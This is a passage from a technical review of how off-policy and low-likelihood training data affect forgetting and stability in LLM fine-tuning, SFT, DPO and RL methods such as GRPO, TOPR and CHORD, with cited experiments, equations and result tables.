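| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 | 0.083 |
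| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 | 0.512 |

The learning rate exaggerates the jump for Korean. Han and colleagues chose each rate by how much the model learned, and the Korean runs used a rate about three times as high as the others in the table. For Pythia-410M, the higher rate roughly quadrupled forgetting and added almost no learning. Across different models, the correlation between the share and forgetting was 0.60, below the 0.7 threshold for success that they had set in advance.

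Their explanation concerns tokens that the training text lacks altogether. At every position, the SFT gradient slightly lowers the logits of all tokens except the correct one, so a missing token gets a long series of tiny pushes in the same direction. The Adam optimiser then enlarges them. For a steady gradient $g$, the size of its step is roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$. A gradient of $10^{-6}$ therefore produces 99% of a full step. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ cuts the step to about 1%. When Han and colleagues did this for the output layer alone, it removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, generally without reducing what the models learned.

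Perplexity can't detect this kind of damage, because it measures only the probability of tokens in the training text. The mechanism matters most when the new data use a different vocabulary, as Korean text does. For English instructions from Alpaca, freezing the output layer removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the Pythia models, so the mechanism can't explain much of the damage from ordinary chat data.

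### Where likelihood does predict the outcome

Perplexity has predicted the gains from fine-tuning more reliably than the damage. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that perplexity consistently predicted how effective SFT was, often better than the similarity between the training data and the benchmark did.

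*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It compares summaries of legal opinions by Qwen3-14B, GPT-5-mini and human experts as training data for smaller student models. Qwen3-14B's summaries had the lowest perplexity under the students, and students trained on them performed best. Training on expert summaries did the most damage to the largest student, which also had the largest perplexity gap between expert and Qwen summaries. But Qwen's summaries were probably also easier to imitate for other reasons, and the experiment didn't control for summary quality.

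The match between student and teacher may affect forgetting too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base. The paper attributes this to the closer match between the two Qwen models. However, the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen student was a base model, so the two students also differed in which abilities they could forget.

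The strongest evidence for the likelihood explanation comes from a study of individual words. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied how a new fact spills over into unrelated answers. They used a language model to write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, and inserted them one at a time into a model's training. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, the model also described polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

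They measured spillover by giving the model unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and averaging the ratio

$$\frac{\text{keyword's probability after training}}{\text{keyword's probability before training}}$$

Of eight measures taken before training, the keyword's probability in the new text predicted spillover best, better than the loss on the whole text. In PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, spillover was common when that probability was below one in a thousand and rare when it was higher. Each keyword appeared in 110 texts, and the pattern held within these groups. All texts in a group had the same probabilities in the denominator of the spillover measure, so the pattern isn't just an effect of dividing by small numbers.

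Sun and colleagues then took the 48 texts with the most spillover and made the keyword far more likely by adding intermediate phrases that led up to it. The median reduction in spillover was 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Ordinary rewriting helped less, so extra text alone can't explain the result.

They could not establish why surprising words spread. Memorising an unlikely word requires a larger change in its probability, but spillover rose along with memorisation only in PaLM-2, not in Llama or Gemma. Discarding the largest 8% of parameter updates cut PaLM-2's spillover by a median of 96% while leaving memorisation largely intact, so a small share of large updates accounted for most of the spillover. This is close to what the original argument about unlikely tokens predicts, although that argument concerns the loss of general ability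 and this result concerns the spread of a single fact.

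## Negative examples, out-of-date samples and expert data in reinforcement learning

Off-policy data has a clearer link to training collapse in RL than in SFT. SFT only raises the probability of its demonstrations, and the gradient from each one shrinks as the model learns it. RL and preference tuning also lower the probability of bad responses, and on a fixed dataset the gradient from those responses doesn't necessarily shrink. In the best-documented collapses, the model had recently generated the training text itself, so the cause can't have been an outside source or an unfamiliar style.

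### Why bad examples have no natural stopping point

Suppose an RL program gives good responses a reward of +1 and bad ones −1, and trains on a fixed set of responses from an older policy $\mu$. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that the simplest RL algorithm, REINFORCE, then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{good}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{bad}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

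The first sum is the SFT objective with weights added, and it cannot exceed zero because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. The second part has no upper limit. Lowering a bad response's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million improves the objective, and lowering it to one in a billion improves it further.

The gradient at the logits shows the same asymmetry. If we treat each whole response as a single choice, the gradient on its logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the response's current probability. The gradient therefore vanishes as training moves a good response towards $p = 1$, but approaches its maximum and stays there as training moves a bad response towards $p = 0$. Each update on the bad response is limited in size, but the updates continue indefinitely and drive its logit towards minus infinity.

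Sampling fresh responses from the model prevents this, because a model that gives a bad response a probability of one in a million will almost never write it, and so training will almost never lower that probability further. In a fixed dataset, the response comes up as often as before, so training keeps lowering its probability.

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) fixes this by weighting good and bad responses differently. Good responses keep a weight of one, as in SFT, while bad responses get the classical importance weight $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, capped at one. The table follows a bad response that the older policy generated with probability 0.2.

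| Current probability | Push without a weight | TOPR weight | Push under TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective has an upper limit, and that any fixed minimum weight on bad responses would remove the limit.

The experiments with TOPR used Llama 3 8B, which wrote 16 answers to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. Each algorithm made one pass through those answers. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers were degenerate and lacked the required final line. TOPR kept improving. Training on the correct answers alone also avoided collapse but reached a substantially lower accuracy. TOPR did best when correct answers carried only 10–20% of the total weight.

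Gradient clipping can hide this kind of instability. In the standard setup, importance weights without a cap worked as well as TOPR, although the average gradient kept growing as the data aged. Le Roux and colleagues then raised the clipping limit from 1 to 100 and the share of wrong answers in the training data from about 33% to 60%. With these changes, the uncapped version produced bad reasoning in 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for the untrained model. TOPR's results also got worse, but it still improved on the untrained model.

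These results are relevant to Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which gives less weight to unlikely demonstrations. TOPR applies a similar weight, but only to bad examples, where the objective needs it. A variant that also gave less weight to unlikely good responses was no more stable than TOPR. It matched TOPR when good examples were plentiful, and its peak accuracy was slightly higher, but it did worse when they were scarce because it couldn't recover good responses that had become unlikely.

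### The squeezing effect

Preference tuning teaches a model from pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. The most common method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between zero and one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the margin between the two responses. Unlike plain REINFORCE, DPO makes smaller updates as the margin grows.

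The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response drops by 10 and that of the rejected response drops by 40. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, even though the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less likely.

Several groups had observed such drops in practice. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain where the probability goes. When a step of size $s$ pushes down response $y$, every logit changes by

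$$z_v \leftarrow z_v + s\,(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y])$$

Each of the other responses rises in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely of them rises most. In the following invented example, a model chooses among four responses and takes one step of size 1 against either its most likely response, A, or a very unlikely one, D.

| Response | Before | After pushing down A | After pushing down D |
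|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.595 | 0.803 |
| B, the best answer | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.056 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

Pushing down A raises the probabilities of all the others. Pushing down D lowers D by less than one percentage point, B by six and C by three, and all of that probability goes to A. The step multiplies A's share by $e^{0.7} \approx 2.0$ and B's by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$, and the softmax then rescales the shares to sum to one. B ends up lower because the total grows by a factor of about 1.8 before the rescaling.

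Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the response being pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. The effect on the remaining responses is worse when the model's predictions are sharply peaked and when the response being pushed down was already unlikely. A model's own samples mostly resemble A, while rejected responses from another source may resemble D. Low likelihood therefore contributes directly to the damage, even without an oversized gradient.

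The example leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. If B were chosen and D rejected at the same position in the text, the effects on A and C would cancel exactly and B's probability would rise. In a real pair, the two responses usually diverge within a few tokens, after which the model predicts from different contexts and the effects cancel only partly.

Measurements on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models fit the theory. Over eight epochs of DPO, chosen and rejected responses, their paraphrases and unrelated text all became less likely. Ren and Sutherland found that the lost probability went to the model's most likely token at each position, with the total log-probability of those tokens rising from −113 to −63. A longer SFT stage before DPO, which makes predictions more peaked, made the probability of the other responses fall faster.

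Their remedy was to train Qwen1.5-1.8B on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones during the SFT stage, so that DPO would later lower the probability of text the model was already likely to produce. They then used two language models to compare its answers with those of a model given the usual SFT.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
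|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. Both models used the same off-policy preference pairs, so this experiment comes unusually close to varying the likelihood of the data while holding its source fixed. The test is imperfect because the extended SFT stage also had twice as many examples.

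### Static and on-policy preference data

If unlikely rejected responses cause the harm, a model's own responses should make better preference data. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) reached that conclusion in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, from experiments on toy problems and full-sized language models. Methods that sampled from the current model, or that lowered the likelihood of some responses, outperformed offline methods and those that only raised likelihood. They argue that such methods are mode-seeking and can therefore move probability quickly from one response to another, which would make lowering the likelihood of responses useful despite its risks.

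The advantage of on-policy pairs does not hold for every model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ran two rounds of DPO on three models. The static pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses from various models, and the on-policy pairs came from the model being trained. The same preference model ranked both sets. The table shows the change in length-corrected win rate against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark.

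| Model | Win rate at start | Round 1, static | Round 1, on-policy | Round 2 after static, static | Round 2 after static, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | +3.14 | +9.45 | +0.10 | +12.84 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.12 | +12.65 | +5.58 | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Phi-2 | 5.81 | +0.16 | −1.60 | +0.47 | −1.05 |

In the first round, on-policy data helped Llama-3 three times as much as static data did, but helped Zephyr only 0.4 times as much. After one round of training on static data, Zephyr benefited four times as much from on-policy data as from static data. Phi-2 improved slightly with static data and got slightly worse with on-policy data, though both changes are small enough to be noise.

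Sun and colleagues propose that preference tuning has two stages, in which a model first needs diverse examples to learn what people prefer and later high-quality examples to refine its behaviour. Zephyr began with short answers that rarely beat the reference, so pairs of its own responses often contained two weak answers. The static data contained better answers than it could write.

These results give no evidence that static data destabilised training. The squeezing effect may still have occurred, but for Zephyr the benefit of training on better responses evidently outweighed it.

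Work on other languages also supports training on a model's own responses. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had two multilingual models write 64 responses to each prompt. They paired the response that a reward model scored highest with one that scored about two standard deviations below average. DPO on these pairs never lowered a model's average score in any language by more than 1.3 points. Pairs from another source helped less, but sampling new responses during training was no better than using the fixed set.

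In the same study, DPO seemed to preserve older abilities better than SFT, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the loss function. The SFT runs used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴, forty times the 5×10⁻⁶ used for DPO, and learning rate strongly affects forgetting. When the smaller model was trained with SFT on its own highest-scoring responses, it lost between 3.0 and 10.6 points, depending on the language. This is another case in which SFT on a model's own text caused forgetting.

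### Reused rollouts and mismatched software

Generating responses takes a lot of computing time, so most large RL runs reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates or generate text with an older copy of the model. Either choice makes the training slightly off-policy.

Even with no lag, the mismatch between the generating and training programs remains. It matters most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different sub-network and noticeably change its probability.

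The standard correction multiplies each response's gradient by the importance weight, which is a product over tokens:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If every token has become 1% more likely, a response of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$. In practice, per-token ratios above and below one partly cancel, but the weights can still vary enormously between responses.

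RL programs such as GRPO therefore weight each token by its own ratio alone, which would be 1.01 here. This keeps the variance down but introduces an error, because it ignores how much the probability of reaching that point in the text has changed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, prove that the error is at most proportional to

$$e^{D} - 1, \qquad D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left|\log w_t\right|$$

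If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.0001, this factor is 0.105. If each ratio is 1.01, the factor is about 21,000, and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. The bound is pessimistic because it ignores how changes in opposite directions can cancel, but it shows why drift must be kept so small when responses are long.

#### What clipping does

GRPO also clips the ratio, which is a separate operation from capping the length of the gradient. For a response with advantage $A$, meaning its reward relative to the group average, each token contributes

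$$\min\left(w_t A,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

The gradient is zero whenever the clipped term is the smaller of the two and the ratio is outside the permitted range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the multiplier on a token's log-probability gradient is as follows.

| | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good response, $A = 1$ | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Bad response, $A = -1$ | 0 | −1.1 | −2 |

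Clipping stops the downward push on a bad token once the token's probability has fallen by a fifth. In plain REINFORCE, this push continued without limit and caused the collapse. Clipping does not limit the push on a bad token that has become more likely since the model wrote it, and in that case the push grows with the probability ratio.

Clipping also discards useful signal, especially from unlikely tokens. A good token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0013 has a ratio of 1.3 and stops contributing to the update, while one that rises from 0.70 to 0.80 has a ratio of 1.14 and still contributes. PPO introduced this kind of clipping. In the GSM8K experiment by Le Roux and colleagues, it didn't collapse but soon stopped improving, because the ratios for most of the data had moved outside the clipping range.

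Li and colleagues compared several corrections on Qwen3-8B-Base, changing only how GRPO weights each token. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Treatment of the ratio | Score |
|---|---|
| Ignore it, with a weight of 1 for every token | 47.26 |
| Use it without clipping | 48.13 |
| Clip it (GRPO) | 49.05 |
| Clip it with a higher upper limit (DAPO) | 51.24 |
| Use the geometric mean over the response, clipped (GSPO) | 52.44 |
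| Cap the weight but keep the token's gradient (CISPO) | 54.44 |

Training that ignored the mismatch scored less than two points below GRPO, so mild staleness doesn't necessarily ruin a run. CISPO, which limits large weights without dropping the tokens, scored over five points higher than GRPO, apparently because clipping did more harm by discarding useful signal than good by protecting the run.

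#### Selective importance sampling

Li and colleagues propose Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), which applies a random test to each token and treats the tokens that pass as on-policy. A token passes with probability $w_t / M_t$, where $M_t$ is the largest ratio among the old model's most likely tokens at that position. Tokens that pass get a weight of one, and the others keep their usual weight.

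Suppose the old model gave "0.15" and "8" a probability of 0.5 each, and the current model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios of current to old probability are 1.2 and 0.8, so "0.15" always passes and "8" passes two-thirds of the time. Among the tokens that pass, 60% are "0.15", which matches the current model.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that a weight of one adds no bias holds only for the tokens that pass, and the program also trains on those that fail. In this example, the total weight is 0.50 for "0.15" and 0.47 for "8", which is closer to no correction than to the exact correction of 0.60 and 0.40.

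SIS nevertheless raised GRPO's average from 49.05 to 52.59 and DAPO's from 51.24 to 55.14. Without clipping, SIS reached 51.81, over four points more than giving every token a weight of one. The proof doesn't explain that gap, since the two treatments should be similar when ratios are close to one.

#### Logged collapses

Li and colleagues tested staleness directly by reusing each batch of rollouts for 4, 8 or 16 updates on the same 8-billion-parameter model. More reuse lowered accuracy on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. SIS did better at every level of reuse, but its accuracy still declined with more reuse.

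Training collapsed completely on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with DAPO. Accuracy peaked and then fell, the entropy of the model's predictions dropped almost to zero, and the gradient norm spiked by two orders of magnitude. One fix, Rollout Routing Replay (R3), records which sub-networks handled each token during generation and uses the same ones during training. R3 and SIS each prevented part of the instability, and together they gave the highest accuracy and the steadiest run. This suggests that R3 left some of the mismatch uncorrected, probably the part due to reused rollouts.

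A table of final results can hide such a collapse. In the paper's main comparison, DAPO still averages about 53 on this model, against 58 with SIS. The DAPO score probably comes from a checkpoint before the run failed.

The strongest evidence that mismatched software can cause a collapse is still the earlier pair of Qwen3 runs, which were identical except that one had the mismatch, and only that one collapsed. In both experiments the model had written its own training text, so the text itself mattered less than whether the program had the correct probability of that text at the time the model wrote it.

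Li and colleagues describe other fixes that also limit the influence of tokens with unreliable ratios, whether or not the tokens are unlikely. Some mask tokens whose two probabilities differ too much, and others filter them out.

### Expert solutions mixed into RL

RL struggles when a model almost never solves a problem, because it then has no success to reinforce. A common remedy is to add solutions from a stronger model. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, introduce a method called CHORD that combines the two losses:

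$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

They generated new rollouts before every update in their standard setup, so the expert solutions were the only substantial source of off-policy text.

With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, a base model's reward rose steadily, while an instruction-tuned model's reward was unstable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the state of each model before training. A base model has no settled way of answering, so expert solutions help to form one. An instruction-tuned model already has a sharply peaked policy, so fitting expert solutions that follow a different pattern takes large updates, which can disrupt what the model does well.

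This explanation agrees with the finding by Diao and colleagues that tokens contradicting a confident prediction are the harmful ones. But the evidence is thin, with reward curves at only a single value of $\alpha$. Also, if a base model rarely earns a reward at the start, a change in its behavior can hardly lower its reward.

#### A temporary drop

SFT on the same kind of data often lowered an instruction-tuned model's scores before raising them, so its apparent effect depended on when the model was tested. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's mathematics answers were normally about 660 tokens long, while the solutions from DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than 6,100. During SFT on those solutions, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell for the first few epochs, rose above its original level and then fell slightly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained to use software tools, scored 46.2 before SFT, 34.0 after one epoch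 and 69.8 at its best checkpoint.

SFT cut the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the AMC 2023 competition problems from 33.1% to 22.5%. Zhang and colleagues call this a performance collapse, but they report only a lower final score, not a sudden failure during the run. RL after SFT raised the model's accuracy to 36.2%, still below the 39.1% it reached with RL alone.

#### Weighting the expert's tokens

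Adding expert data to RL could destabilise the model's predictions by raising or lowering their entropy, depending on how tokens were weighted. Entropy rose sharply with ordinary SFT weights, as the expert text disrupted the model's existing patterns. When each token was weighted by the probability the model gave it, as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning, entropy collapsed below its level in pure RL. This weighting reinforces tokens to which the model already gives high probability, so the model becomes overconfident and stops exploring.

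CHORD weights each expert token by $p(1-p)$, which is largest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. The table compares this weight with two alternatives, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for mathematics and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for tool use.

| Weight on expert tokens | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert data | 55.0 | 12.6 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 59.7 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 78.5 |
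| 1 for the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, 0 for the rest | 58.8 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 77.8 |
| $(1-p)^\gamma$, which favours unlikely tokens | 34.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 73.4 |

When training favoured unlikely tokens, the model's mathematics scores fell well below their level before training. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that too much weight on unlikely tokens disrupts the model. But the weight $(1-p)^\gamma$ never exceeds one, so unlikely tokens get no more weight than in ordinary SFT, while likely tokens get almost none. The result resembles that of the ProFit experiment that trained only on unlikely tokens. In both cases, much of the damage may come from losing the steadying influence of likely tokens.

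The high-entropy version worked well, even though it gives full weight to unlikely tokens wherever the model is unsure. The harmful version also gives nearly full weight to unlikely tokens where the model is confident of something else, so these tokens in particular may cause the harm. But the two versions also differ greatly in how many tokens they use, so the comparison can't confirm this.

#### Changing the amount of expert data or the expert

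Zhang and colleagues also improved results by lowering the expert's share, $\alpha$, from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps of mathematics training. Reward fell at first, then rose higher than with any fixed share. In their main experiments, this schedule reached 60.8% on AMC problems, compared with 52.1% for RL alone and 58.4% for SFT followed by RL. A fixed share of 0.1 with the $p(1-p)$ token weight reached 62.5%, so the weighting made the schedule largely unnecessary.

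Another method, LUFFY, puts expert solutions into GRPO's groups of rollouts. This can turn the model's own answers into negative examples. If the model fails eight times and the expert's solution is correct, the group's average reward is 1/9, so every failed answer gets a negative advantage. Without the expert's solution, all eight would have had the same reward and contributed nothing. On tool use, LUFFY scored 76.1, slightly below the 77.1 for RL without expert data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the extra weight LUFFY gives unlikely expert tokens, but they didn't test the effect of that weighting separately.

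For the tool-use task, Zhang and colleagues also tested a different expert, replacing DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose concise style was closer to the student's. SFT followed by RL improved from 76.1 to 77.7, and CHORD with a declining share improved from 77.6 to 78.1. With the $p(1-p)$ weight, the score barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.3. These results are consistent with unfamiliar text causing some of the harm and the token weights already removing it. But the differences are small, and they judged how close the styles were from sample answers, without measuring how likely either expert's text was under the student.
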